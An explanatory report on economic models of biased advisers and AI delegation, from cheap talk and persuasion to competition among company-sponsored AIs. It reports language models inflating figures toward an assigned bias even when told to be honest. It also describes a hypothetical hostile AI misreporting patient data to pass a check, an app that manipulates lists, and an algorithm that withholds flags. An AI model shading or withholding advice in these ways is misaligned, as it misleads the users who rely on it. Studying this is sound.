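The rule also holds for more policies. If the president gives three policies odds of 16 to 4 to 1, the best minister gives them odds of 4 to 2 to 1. At the same cost of information as in the table, a like-minded minister considers only the favourite and succeeds 76% of the time by the president's estimate, while the best minister also considers the runner-up and succeeds 78% of the time. In a 2025 revision, Ilinov and colleagues state that a small difference in belief always does more good than harm, even when the president favours one policy.

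Their most useful result for this report is a proof that the president can get the same patterns of choices from a minister with different beliefs as from one who shares her beliefs but likes particular policies. In the example, a minister who agrees that R is 70% likely but gets an extra 0.2 from choosing L behaves exactly like the minister who thinks R is 60% likely. The difference in preferences helps here because it makes the minister seriously consider a policy he would otherwise dismiss. Paying him 0.2 to choose L would have the same effect on his choices, but it would cost the president money.

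The equivalence depends on payoffs in which one policy is right and all the others are equally wrong. With other payoffs it can fail, and a minister with different preferences may then serve the president strictly better than any minister who differs only in belief.

### Advisers biased against the first choice

In *When is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?*, Evans and Reiche call an expert a contrarian if his preferences are biased against the option the decision-maker would choose without advice, and a conformist if they are biased in favour of it. Ilinov and colleagues' minister with a liking for L is a mild contrarian. Both kinds of expert have a preference gap, and which one serves the decision-maker better depends on what the expert knows or can learn and on how the decision-maker's uncertainty is distributed.

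Evans and Reiche find that the conformist is better when the distribution of the unknown state has a single peak and the contrarian is better when it has two, provided that the distribution is symmetric and the expert either knows everything already or can easily learn in fine detail. An example with two options suggests why. Suppose A's lead over B can be −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 or 7 points, with an average of 2, so that A is the first choice. A conformist secretly adds 2 points to A, and a contrarian adds 2 points to B. The conformist gives bad advice only when the lead is −1, and the contrarian only when it is 1. If the distribution has a single peak, with chances of 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1 in 32, the conformist is wrong 5 times in 32 and the contrarian 10 times. If it has two peaks, with chances of 5, 10, 1, 1, 10 and 5 in 32, the conformist is wrong 10 times and the contrarian once. Each bias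 does harm only when the option it works against is slightly ahead, and the shape of the distribution determines how often that happens.

If the expert can get only coarse information, the contrarian is better because he acquires more of it on average. The conformist is content with A, which is what will be chosen if nobody learns anything. The contrarian is also better when the expert's evidence is verifiable, because he has less incentive to hide evidence that is unfavourable to him. Hiding it leads to A, which the conformist wants and the contrarian is trying to avoid.

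### Loyal or better informed

People often have to choose between a loyal adviser and a better-informed one. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, an expert, or both. The loyal adviser's preferences are closer to the leader's, but the expert has better information. All three start with the same beliefs. The advisers get their information without effort and send messages that the leader cannot check.

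The unknown state lies between 0 and 1, and each person sees a yes-or-no signal that is more often "yes" when the state is high. The leader sets her decision at the average state given all the signals she trusts. If she trusts both her own signal and the expert's, her possible decisions are 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, so a lie by the expert moves her decision by 1/4. The expert wants a higher decision than she does, and the difference is his preference gap. If the gap is at most 1/8, he is honest, because a lie would put her decision at least as far above his ideal as the truth would leave it below.

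Adding the loyal adviser can make the expert dishonest. If the loyal adviser's information is nearly as good as the expert's, the leader's possible decisions are only about 1/5 apart. A lie then moves her decision less, and the expert stays honest only if his gap is no more than about 1/10. Suppose consulting costs little and the loyal adviser's own gap is small enough for him to be honest. If the expert's gap is 0.09, the leader consults both, and her average squared error is about 1/30. If it is 0.11, she does best to consult the expert alone, with an error of 1/24. If it is 0.13, the expert is not honest even when consulted alone, so she consults only the loyal adviser. If she relied on her own signal alone, her error would be 1/18.

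When the expert's gap is just above the limit, the decision-maker may be able to keep both advisers if the loyal one sometimes misreports. The loyal adviser's message then counts for less, so the expert's message influences her more and the expert stays honest. Migrow and colleagues give examples such as Barack Obama's decision to keep George W. Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates. These cases fit the model but don't test it, since other explanations fit them too.

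In this model, the leader never benefits from the expert's different preferences. She accepts them because he knows more than she does, but she would prefer an equally informed expert who shared her preferences.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | How the adviser differs | Does he bear a cost of effort? | Best adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suen (2004) | Beliefs | Not needed | One who leans as the person does |
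| Che and Kartik | Beliefs | Yes | One with a different opinion, in either direction |
| Ilinov and colleagues | Beliefs, or equivalent preferences | Yes | One with the same lean, but weaker |
| Evans and Reiche | Preferences | In some versions | Conformist or contrarian, depending on information |
| Migrow and colleagues | Preferences | No | The smaller preference gap, if equally informed |

Some of the disagreement about which way an adviser should lean comes from measuring the lean against different people. Carla's best adviser leans towards A compared with a neutral person, but not compared with Carla. The minister at 60% leans towards R compared with a neutral person and towards L compared with the president. Suen and Ilinov and colleagues therefore agree that the adviser should share the person's first choice. They differ on how strongly he should favour it, and the effort of gathering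 evidence explains the difference. An adviser with exactly the person's lean makes the best recommendations when gathering evidence takes no effort, but when it takes effort, a weaker lean motivates him to keep looking.

The kind of decision also matters. In Che and Kartik's model the decision can be any number, so there is no default for the adviser to favor or oppose, and an adviser whose opinion is above the decision-maker's is as motivated as one whose opinion is equally far below it. They contrast this with jury models, which allow only two verdicts. A juror who dislikes the verdict the court would reach without more evidence has nothing to lose by looking for some, because at worst that verdict stands. He therefore has a motive to investigate even if he differs from the decision-maker only in what he wants. When the decision is a number, evidence can move it closer to what the adviser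 wants or further away, and on average these effects cancel. So a difference in preferences can motivate investigation when the choice is between a few options, but may not when the decision is a matter of degree.

The models also conflict over who should make the final decision. Che and Kartik find that the decision-maker should keep it. In the example with μ = 1, evidence is worth 1.25 to the adviser when the decision-maker has the final say, but only 0.5 when he has it, because he no longer has to persuade anyone. They call this weaker incentive to find evidence complacency. In an earlier model by Aghion and Tirole, authority makes an agent more eager to investigate. That model leaves out complacency by assuming that the agent and the decision-maker would make the same choice if neither learned anything. When an adviser differs only in preferences, Che and Kartik find that giving him authority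 doesn't change his effort, but the decision-maker still loses control.

In Ilinov and colleagues' model, it makes no difference whether the president or the minister decides. When the minister at 60% recommends L, the president's probability for L rises from 30% to 64%, so she does what he would have done. This result depends on a policy being either right or wrong. If the decision were a number, she would adjust his recommendation a little towards her own view, and he would expect that. If she keeps the decision, there is also a risk that the two settle into a pattern in which he learns nothing and she ignores him.

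Ilinov and colleagues also doubt that the need to persuade makes people learn more. In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser can only choose how hard to look for one kind of evidence. Ilinov and colleagues conjecture that an adviser who could choose what to look for would probably collect different evidence, picked for its power to persuade, rather than more evidence.

A decision-maker can partly delegate a decision by letting a biased expert investigate while keeping the right to stop him and decide herself. Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova (2023) find that this right benefits her when her preferences are far from the expert's but may hurt her when they are close. When she cannot verify an adviser's advice, the gap between their preferences creates further problems. Limits on delegated decisions can reduce these problems.

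Surprising advice is informative whether or not the adviser made any effort to get it, as long as Carla knows which way he leans. Disagreement gives an adviser a useful incentive to investigate only if effort is costly to him and he would otherwise do too little. An AI system has such a cost only if its objective includes one, such as a penalty for long reasoning or for paid searches. A designer who controls that penalty can lower it, which is more direct than giving the system beliefs or preferences that differ from the user's. Lowering the penalty also removes most of the reason to introduce those differences. In the two-policy example, the best minister beats the like-minded one by 3.5 percentage points, but by only 0.15 points if information costs a quarter as much.

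## Advice shaded towards the AI's own goal

The algorithms in the shortlist models are sincere, meaning that they show the items they rank highest even if a different list would lead to a result they prefer. An algorithm that anticipates the person's choice can instead show a list that gets it a better result, and she can then no longer use its ranking to predict what it will show.

Suppose a booking app earns $10 if the person takes x2, $2 if she takes x1 and nothing if she takes x3. She values only x1, has a factor of 1/2 per inversion and takes x1 57% of the time on her own. A sincere app without noise lists its top two, x2 and x1. She then takes x1 two-thirds of the time and the app earns $4.67 on average, so it helps her even though it earns more when she takes x2. If it lists x2 and x3 instead, it earns $6.67 on average because she takes x2 two-thirds of the time, but she never gets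 x1. The preference gap is the same in both cases, and she is worse off in the second because the app uses its knowledge of how she chooses.

An adviser whose only role is to report what he knows can't remove the listener's options, but he can slant the report towards his own goal. Economists call advice "cheap talk" if the adviser loses nothing by giving it and the listener can't verify it.

### How much a biased adviser can credibly say

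The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose Dana is deciding what share of her savings to put into a fund. The right share for her, x, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Her adviser knows x and she doesn't. He earns a commission, so he would like her to invest b more than is right for her. If she invests a, their losses are

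Dana: (a − x)²

Adviser: (a − x − b)²

Suppose b is 0.12 and both of them know it. If Dana invested whatever the adviser recommended, he would recommend x + 0.12. If she subtracted 0.12 from every recommendation, he would recommend x + 0.24 and again get what he wants. The same happens with any fixed correction, so she can't rely on an exact figure from him.

Dana can rely on a vaguer message. Suppose the adviser says "low" when x is below 0.26 and "high" otherwise. She then does best to invest the midpoint of the range he has indicated, which is 0.13 or 0.63. He has no reason to lie, because when x is 0.2 he would like her to invest 0.32, which is closer to 0.13, and when x is 0.3 he would like 0.42, which is closer to 0.63. At the cut-off he would like 0.38, halfway between her two responses. For any bias b that allows two messages, the same condition gives a cut-off of 1/2 − 2b.

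A range of length ℓ adds ℓ³/12 to Dana's mean squared error, so with these two messages it is

(0.26³ + 0.74³) / 12 = 0.035

Without advice she would invest half her savings, and her mean squared error would be 1/12, or 0.083. Advice reduces her typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) from 29 percentage points of her savings to 19. The adviser also gains, because his average loss falls from 0.098 to 0.050.

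"Low" is the more precise message because it goes against the adviser's interest. "High" has to cover a wide range, or he would use it too often for her to believe it. With more than two messages, each range is 4b longer than the one below it, so N messages fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

| Adviser's bias b | Most messages possible | Dana's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
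| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | 0.083 |

These are the best outcomes for each bias. There is also an equilibrium in which the adviser talks at random and Dana ignores him, and the model doesn't guarantee that they avoid it. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that both sides expect to do best with the largest possible number of messages, and that Dana then does better the closer their preferences are. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, so the theorem stands. A preference gap doesn't help Dana in this model, because the adviser already has his information and needs no incentive to look for it.

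### Correcting for a known bias

Dana can't subtract the bias because her adviser anticipates the correction. Many sources of advice don't react to being corrected. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is as useful as an accurate one to anybody who knows about the error. Similarly, if a program always reports x + 0.12, whatever its users do with the figure, Dana can subtract 0.12 and invest exactly the right share.

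This correction works only if the bias is constant. The average squared bias equals the square of the mean bias plus the variance of the bias, and the correction removes only the mean. Any unpredictable variation remains and has the same effect as error. Suppose the program adds nothing half the time and 0.24 the other half, and Dana can't tell which it has done. If she uses its figures uncorrected, the average squared bias is 0.0288. If she subtracts the mean of 0.12, she is still 0.12 too high or too low every time, so the average squared bias is 0.0144.

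*The Economics of Advice* (Ottaviani, 2000) studies an adviser who doesn't know whether a client will correct for his bias. A share p of clients are sophisticated and do correct for it, while the rest are naive and follow his recommendation literally. In one equilibrium he adds b/(1 − p) to the truth. With b = 0.12 and half the clients naive, he adds 0.24. He doesn't exaggerate further because the naive clients would then overshoot even his own goal by too much. The sophisticated clients subtract 0.24 and learn x exactly, which they could not do if everyone were sophisticated. The naive clients invest 0.24 too much. Teaching more clients to correct for bias makes the adviser exaggerate more, which harms those who still don't, although Ottaviani suspects that this may change if nobody can invest less than 0 or more than 1.

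Dana can be better off not knowing which way her adviser leans. Suppose he is equally likely to want her to invest 0.12 too much or 0.12 too little. She has no reason to adjust his figures, so he has no reason to exaggerate. Ottaviani shows that she can then follow any recommendation between 0.12 and 0.88. Her mean squared error is 0.012, about a third of the 0.035 she gets with a strategic adviser whose bias she knows. Knowing the bias is therefore most useful when the adviser doesn't change his advice to offset her corrections.

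### What language models do with an assigned bias

Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, put language models in the adviser's position. Each prompt stated the bias, the payoffs and x to six decimal places, and asked for one message without an explanation. The biases were 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximise its own payoff and some stressed honesty. Each combination of model, bias and wording used the same 200 values of x.

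Hasani Balyani and colleagues originally planned 12,000 calls to four models. They then added more prompts and four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, for a total of 39,569 calls.

A statistical procedure, rather than a person, estimated x from the messages. It was trained on messages paired with the true x and then applied to other messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues measured how much the messages revealed about which of 20 equal ranges x was in, on a scale from 0 (no information) to 1 (full information). The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its calls.

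| Bias | Most informative strategic advice | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly sent the true value x plus their bias b, so when x was 0.5 and b was 0.12, the typical message was 0.62. When b was 0.01, 99.5% of the messages were within 0.002 of x + b. The wording of the prompt made hardly any difference, and the models inflated their figures even when it stressed honesty.

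The messages were therefore informative but inaccurate. Adding exactly b is the best strategy for an adviser whose clients take every figure literally, because they then do what he wants, but it gains him nothing if they have learned to subtract b. The harm to users depends on whether they know the offset. With a bias of 0.12, a user who takes the messages literally has a squared error of 0.0144, while one who subtracts the bias has almost none.

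Hasani Balyani and colleagues also tested whether the models could give the vaguer, strategic kind of advice. They told each model how many ranges the theory allows for its bias. The reasoning models then named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other models did so in at most 0.5%. The reasoning models may have remembered the textbook formula instead of working it out. When the prompt gave an impossibly high number of ranges, only Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected it with any regularity, in 9% to 35% of its messages.

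Being vague didn't benefit the models in this test. The hint made the model's own result worse in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. At a bias of 0.12, an adviser that states the truth plus the bias has a loss of 0.0144 if the reader corrects for the bias, compared with 0.0496 for the two-message strategy. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show what the models would do if vagueness benefited them. Each call was also a single exchange, so the test can't show whether models would exaggerate more once they learned that users were subtracting the bias.

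The statistical reader in the original plan couldn't interpret messages that named a range. It therefore treated GPT-5.5 as distinguishing only two ranges at a bias of 0.01, although 80% of the model's messages stated one of the seven correct ranges to six decimals. To undo a bias, someone must know both its size and the form in which the model reports.

These results apply most directly to goals that a company writes into a prompt, such as selling an extended warranty. They suggest that a model will shade its figures towards such a goal, and that someone who knows the goal can often undo the shading. They are much weaker evidence about goals that a model acquires in training. The benchmark's prompt gave the bias as a number, so a model that added it may have been doing little more than following an instruction. A goal acquired in training comes with no such number. *Mechanism Design for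 Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) describes such preferences as opaque by-products of training. The bias they produce could vary by topic, in which case a user could not subtract it.

The reader in the benchmark also learned from cases where the truth was known. A driver can do the same with a map app's estimated travel times, because she finds out how long each trip took. Someone who asks a chatbot which job to accept never finds out how the other job would have gone, so she can't measure the chatbot's bias from her own experience.

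### Letting a biased adviser decide

If Dana can't get exact figures from her adviser, she may do better to let him invest for her. He then invests x + 0.12 every time, and her mean squared error is 0.0144. She can reduce this error by capping his investment at 0.88.

| Arrangement, with a known bias of 0.12 | Dana's mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Dana decides without advice | 0.083 |
| Dana decides after hearing "low" or "high" | 0.035 |
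| The adviser decides | 0.014 |
| The adviser decides, up to a limit of 0.88 | 0.012 |

Delegation uses everything the adviser knows but shifts every decision by the same amount towards the adviser's goal, while advice loses most of the detail. Ottaviani shows that in this model delegation is better than advice whenever the advice contains any information, even if the adviser's own information is noisy. Delegation is also better than deciding alone until the bias reaches about 0.29. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) extends the comparison beyond this example and finds that delegation is better unless the conflict of interest is large relative to what the decision-maker doesn't know. Keeping a veto usually makes her worse off.

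Delegation is not always better than advice. *Accept or Reject* finds that when the only choice is whether to accept something, informative advice leads to the same outcome as delegation. *Communication Breakdown* (Rush, Smirnov and Wait, 2010) shows that uncertainty about the adviser's bias can even make advice better than delegation. For example, advice from the adviser who might lean either way leaves Dana with an error of 0.0121, while delegating to him leaves an error of 0.0144.

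In practice a person may delegate more than she realises. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers sign off on every decision. The booking app that lists x2 and x3 has this kind of authority, because the person choosing from its list can't pick x1.

Dana could set a limit of 0.88 because she knew the bias. Bergemann and colleagues work out the best limit when she knows only how likely different biases are. In their model, the AI always wants at least as much as she does, observes x exactly and knows its own bias. If it can do as it likes, her expected loss is the square of the mean bias plus the variance. The best limit is

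1 − √(mean bias² + variance)

provided that no possible bias is larger than this limit. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.24, the limit is 0.83, and it reduces her loss from 0.0288 to 0.0209. Letting the AI choose among several limits doesn't help. Dana would want to give the more biased AI the tighter limit, but that AI would pretend to be the less biased one.

The mean bias and the uncertainty about it have the same effect on the limit, but reducing one makes it more worthwhile to reduce the other. A less biased AI gets more freedom, so Dana gains more from being able to predict what it will do with it. When the mean bias is large, however, more uncertainty can help her. If the mean is 0.31 and the actual bias is equally likely to be some amount above or below that, widening the spread a little beyond 0.22 reduces her loss, because the limit restrains the AI if it turns out to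 be more biased and she still benefits if it turns out to be less biased.

Whether Dana should prefer a small bias or a predictable one therefore depends on what the AI does for her. Suppose one program always adds 0.12, while another is right on average but has errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the programs only report figures and don't react to her corrections, the first is better, because she can subtract the bias. If they invest her money without limits, she loses 0.0144 with the first and 0.0025 with the second.

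The decision to delegate also depends on how much the AI knows. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) give an example with a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Alice can open it and take the contents, which gains her 2 on average, or leave it closed and get nothing. Bob learns one of the two values that the box doesn't contain. If he shared her payoffs and decided for her, she would average 2.33. But his payoff from opening the box is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, with equal probability, so he sometimes opens it when leaving it closed would be better for her, and sometimes does the reverse. She averages 1.92 if he decides, which is less than the 2 she gets by opening it herself, so she should not delegate. Herrmann and colleagues score his choices differently and reach the same conclusion.

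They prove that someone should hand over every possible decision to an AI only if she would come to share its preferences between options after learning what it believes and wants. Much less alignment can be enough for a particular kind of task. The AI may also have options that she lacks, which can make delegation worthwhile despite a large preference gap if they are good, but make it more dangerous if they are bad.

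### When the AI may be friend or foe

Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a more extreme case in *Friend or Foe*. Their AI wants either exactly what its user wants or exactly the opposite. The user can't tell which, so she can't correct for the AI's bias, but she can decide what information to give it.

In the main example, a risky treatment works for 40% of patients. Treating someone who benefits counts as 1, treating someone who doesn't counts as −1, and not treating counts as 0. Without more information, the hospital treats nobody and gets 0. It can give the AI another patient attribute and ask how it relates to success. It then treats every group for which the AI reports a success rate of at least 50%. The hospital can check that the report is consistent with the overall rate of 40%, but it can't check the rate for each group.

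Suppose the attribute divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the smaller group contains exactly the patients who benefit. A friendly AI reports this, and the hospital gains 0.4 per patient. A hostile AI reports that nobody in the smaller group benefits and that two-thirds of the larger group do. Two-thirds of 60% is 40%, so the report passes the check. The hospital then treats the entire larger group, none of whom benefit, and loses 0.6 per patient.

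An attribute that singles out slightly less than 20% of patients limits this damage. The AI can't claim that half of the other patients benefit, because that would put the overall rate of benefit above 40%. It can therefore get only the small group treated.

| What the hospital gives the AI | Best case, friendly AI | Worst case, hostile AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| An attribute that singles out just under 20% of patients | +0.2 | −0.2 |
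| An attribute that splits patients 40/60 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

If the hospital weights these cases by the probability that the AI is friendly or hostile, it should use the 40/60 attribute when the chance of a hostile AI is below one-third. Between one-third and one-half, it should single out the small group, and above one-half it should give the AI nothing. When fewer than a third of patients benefit, a hostile AI can't get the larger group treated, so the hospital should use the most useful attribute if the chance of a hostile AI is below one-half and give the AI nothing if it is higher.

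These figures assume that a friendly AI has the most useful possible attribute and that a hostile AI uses it in the most damaging way possible. An AI whose goal is only to have Dana invest 12 points more than she should is far less dangerous than a true opponent, so the cut-offs are probably too cautious for ordinary preference gaps. Limiting the share of cases that the AI can influence makes sense more generally, because it caps the harm even if nobody knows the AI's goal.

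### When the person is the biased one

The person who uses the algorithm can also be the one with different preferences. Xu (2024), *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, models an organisation that designs an algorithm whose predictions everyone sees. For each case, the organisation either acts on the prediction or leaves the decision to an employee who has additional information but different preferences. One of Xu's examples is the child protection service in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. The highest scores automatically lead to further action, and social workers decide on the rest.

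A numerical example shows why the most informative algorithm may not be the best one. Suppose half of all reports need a visit, and the office considers a missed case and an unnecessary visit equally bad. The social worker's own information is right 75% of the time, but he dislikes visits and makes one only if the chance that it is needed is at least two-thirds. Without an algorithm, he follows his own information and gets 75 of 100 reports right.

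Now suppose the best available algorithm flags 40 of the 100 reports, and 32 of those need a visit. Of the other 60, 18 (30%) need one. The office visits all the flagged cases and is right 32 times. The worker decides on the other 60. Even when his own information points to a visit, the chance that one is needed rises only to 56%, so he never visits, although the office would want him to in those cases. He is right 42 times, which brings the total to 74, fewer than with no algorithm.

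The office does better if the algorithm leaves 15 of the 40 high-risk reports unflagged. The worker now sees 75 unflagged reports, 40% of which need a visit. That rate is just high enough for him to act on his own information, and he gets about 56 of them right. The office also gets 20 of the 25 flagged reports right, for a total of about 76.

| Arrangement | Right decisions per 100 reports |
|---|---|
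| No algorithm | 75 |
| Most informative algorithm, worker decides every case | 72 |
| Most informative algorithm, office decides flagged cases | 74 |
| Algorithm that leaves some high-risk reports unflagged | 76 |
| Most informative algorithm, worker shares the office's standard | 77 |

Xu proves that when the most informative algorithm isn't the best, the best one typically gives as much information as possible in one direction and withholds some in the other. In the example, a flag is as informative as possible, but the absence of a flag is less reassuring than it could be. Xu also shows that leaving a decision to the employee is worthwhile only if his information could lead him to either choice and the organisation, given the same information, would agree with him in both cases. Rules that always require a human decision can therefore make some decisions worse. Xu interprets the European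 Union's requirement of human oversight for high-risk AI as such a rule.

Emmons and colleagues' assistant also withholds information, but because the person makes mistakes. Here the worker reasons correctly but has a different standard. Withholding flags works only if the office knows that standard and how good his information is, and if he understands what a missing flag means. Xu notes that real users might detect such an algorithm and stop trusting it. A worker who learned that the office had knowingly left 15 high-risk reports unflagged would have good reason to stop trusting it.

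In this model, a wider preference gap between the organisation and the employee never helps the organisation for any given prediction. In the example, the office gets better results by persuading the worker to adopt its standard than by hiding information from him. Once he adopts it, the office can show him everything the algorithm finds.

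## Competition among several AIs with different biases

A person can often consult AIs from several companies that want different things from her. If one AI favours a product and another favours its rival, each company has reasons to reveal what the other would hide. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, work out when this competition serves a user about as well as a single AI with exactly her goals, even though no AI on the market has those goals.

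### When biases cancel in the average

Their main condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' goals matches the user's goal. Write u(a, y) for the value to her of taking action a when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for its value to AI number i. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and all adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state of the facts

| w₁U₁(a, y) + ... + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

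Here ε is the largest remaining mismatch. The constant doesn't change which outcome is best, because it adds the same amount to every outcome.

Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults medical AIs, each sponsored by a drug company. Each AI favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drugs. Since every drug has only one maker, these biases cancel out when averaged, as long as every relevant company has an AI on the market.

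Suppose Erin, a doctor, must choose between drug X and drug Y. X works for 30% of her patients and Y for the other 70%. She can't tell which patients are which, but both AIs can. A prescription that works is worth 1 to Erin and 1 to each company, and a company gets another 2 whenever she prescribes its own drug. Company X therefore prefers that she prescribe X even when only Y would work, because it gets 2 instead of 1. Averaged over the two companies, a prescription that works is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and one that fails is worth (2 + 0)/2 = 1, whichever drug it is. Both averages are exactly 1 more than the prescription's value to Erin, so the condition holds with no mismatch.

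### Why one company always gains from the truth

The model has four steps.

1. Each company commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how its AI will reply at any point in any conversation. In practice this is the trained model that the company releases.
2. Erin learns how the AIs behave and decides how to question them and what to make of their answers.
3. A patient arrives, the AIs see the data, and Erin talks to them and prescribes.
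4. Erin and the companies get their payoffs, which depend on what she prescribes and not on whose AI she consulted.

The companies choose their rules in the first step, knowing how Erin will respond in the second. Unlike the adviser in cheap talk, a company can't change its AI's rule once it sees the facts. Economists call this kind of model Bayesian persuasion. Collina and colleagues study its Nash equilibria, the outcomes in which no company could do better by changing only its own rule.

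If only company X has an AI, Erin gains nothing from it. Out of every 100 patients, the AI does best for its sponsor by recommending X for the 30 who need it and for 30 of the 70 who need Y. Its recommendations of X are then right half the time, which is just often enough for Erin to follow them. She gets 70 prescriptions right, as many as if she gave everyone Y. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a single AI of this kind more generally. The user answers a set of yes-or-no questions, and the AI's goal is to have her say yes as often as possible. The paper proves that if the AI persuades her in the way that best serves this goal, it removes at most half of the errors she would make alone, and none if the answers are independent of one another.

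With both AIs on the market, the average payoffs per patient are as follows.

| What Erin hears | Right prescriptions | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so she gives everyone Y | 70% | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| X's AI misleads her and Y's AI is silent | 70% | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| At least one AI tells her the truth | 100% | 1.6 | 2.4 |

If company X's AI misleads Erin, company Y can raise its payoff from 1.5 to 2.4 by having its own AI tell the truth. If both AIs are silent, company X gains by having its AI tell the truth. The companies' payoffs add up to twice Erin's payoff plus a constant, so anything that makes her better off also makes at least one company better off. An outcome in which she misses something useful therefore can't last, because one company would gain by telling her. If the average of the companies' payoffs matches her goal only approximately, she loses at most 2ε by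 the same argument.

### Three kinds of user

Collina and colleagues prove three versions of this result, which differ in how the user behaves.

In the first, she talks to every AI and draws the correct conclusions from all she hears. Her expected benefit in any equilibrium is then at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned AI would give her. This result requires the condition on the average, and also that she would make the same choices whichever company switched to the rule of an aligned AI. The second condition holds if an AI can tell her enough to identify the best action given everything that she and the AIs know, for example by sharing all its data.

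The second version requires only that a perfectly aligned AI could teach the user, through conversation, roughly what each action is worth. If she has only rough estimates and always takes the action that looks best, a tiny difference in what two AIs tell her can change her choice. Collina and colleagues therefore assume that she chooses with some randomness, as in the Plackett–Luce model but using her estimates of the values, and that she reports these estimates honestly in every round.

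Her randomness adds at most ln(number of actions)/λ to her 2ε loss, where λ is 1/β, so a higher λ means less noise. With two actions and λ = 10, this is 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. She also loses something because she learns the values imperfectly. This loss shrinks as the conversation gets longer, provided that her information and the AIs' are substitutes, meaning roughly that each is less useful to someone who already has the other. However, the formula is so conservative that, with the same numbers, it guarantees nothing until the conversation exceeds ten billion billion rounds. Real conversations may need far fewer rounds, but the theorem gives no reason to expect this.

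The third user tries all the AIs, keeps the one that serves her best on average and ignores the rest, like a hospital that signs a contract with one supplier after a trial. The condition on the average alone is enough for her to lose at most 2ε again. If she lost more, any company could attract her by offering the rule of an aligned AI, and at least one would profit from doing so. This case is probably the closest of the three to how people and firms choose software, but it assumes that she can measure how well each AI serves her.

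Earlier results on competing persuaders relied on other assumptions. Ravindran and Cui (2020) found that advisers with exactly opposed goals reveal everything, under a technical condition that can hold only if every state of the facts calls for a different action. Gradwohl and colleagues (2022) let the listener pick one adviser, as in the third result, but assumed that each adviser might be perfectly aligned with her. In *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026), the listener commits in advance to a partly random rule for acting on the reports, which can make truthful reporting an equilibrium for the advisers.

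### Several AIs without competition

Asking several AIs is not enough if the companies behind them ignore one another. Collina and colleagues show this with a judge who gets a payoff of 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one. A prosecutor gets the same payoff as the judge, but only if the judge convicts, and a defence lawyer gets it only if the judge acquits. The two lawyers' payoffs add up exactly to the judge's, so the condition holds.

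In one example, two-thirds of defendants are guilty, and each lawyer plans as if the judge would hear only him. The prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone if she knew only the odds. The defence lawyer declares all the innocent defendants innocent, along with half of the guilty ones. The judge hears both lawyers and reasons correctly, but she averages 5/3 instead of 2. She would also get 5/3 by convicting everyone without hearing either lawyer. If the prosecutor took his rival into account, he would point out the guilty defendants and double his own payoff from 2/3 to 4/3.

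### How closely mixtures of AIs match people

To see whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues tested how well mixtures of AI judgments match a given set of values. They first used 1,000 scenarios from ETHICS, a data set of moral judgments. GPT-4.1 mini scored each scenario under a prompt that described an ordinary person who relies on gut feeling, and these scores stood in for the user's values. GPT-4.1 then reworded the prompt in 100 ways, and each version served as a slightly different AI. In a second test, people's average film ratings from the MovieLens data set stood in for the user's values, and the AIs were 100 versions of a prompt describing a typical film viewer.

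On data not used for fitting, the best mixture with weights adding up to 1 had 52% less squared error than the best single AI on the moral scenarios and 71% less on the films. When the weights only had to be non-negative, the best mixtures used about 18 of the 100 AIs for the moral scenarios and about 26 for the films. Results were similar when the prompts described quite different characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

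The moral test is weak evidence about people, because one model played both the user and the AIs. The film test uses real ratings, but the plain average of its 100 AIs did worse than the best single AI. Collina and colleagues expect the condition to hold partly because companies may all aim at the user's goals and miss at random, in which case a plain average should come close to those goals. The AIs in the film test seem to have missed partly in the same direction, which isn't surprising because they were all one model given reworded prompts.

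Even if the AIs' errors are independent, it may take many AIs for them to cancel out. By the paper's formula, with ten actions and ten states of the facts, 415 independent AIs are enough to bring the mismatch below 0.1 with 95% probability. At a mismatch of 0.1, the user can still lose 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer AIs may be enough, especially with well-chosen weights, but only a handful of companies make leading models.

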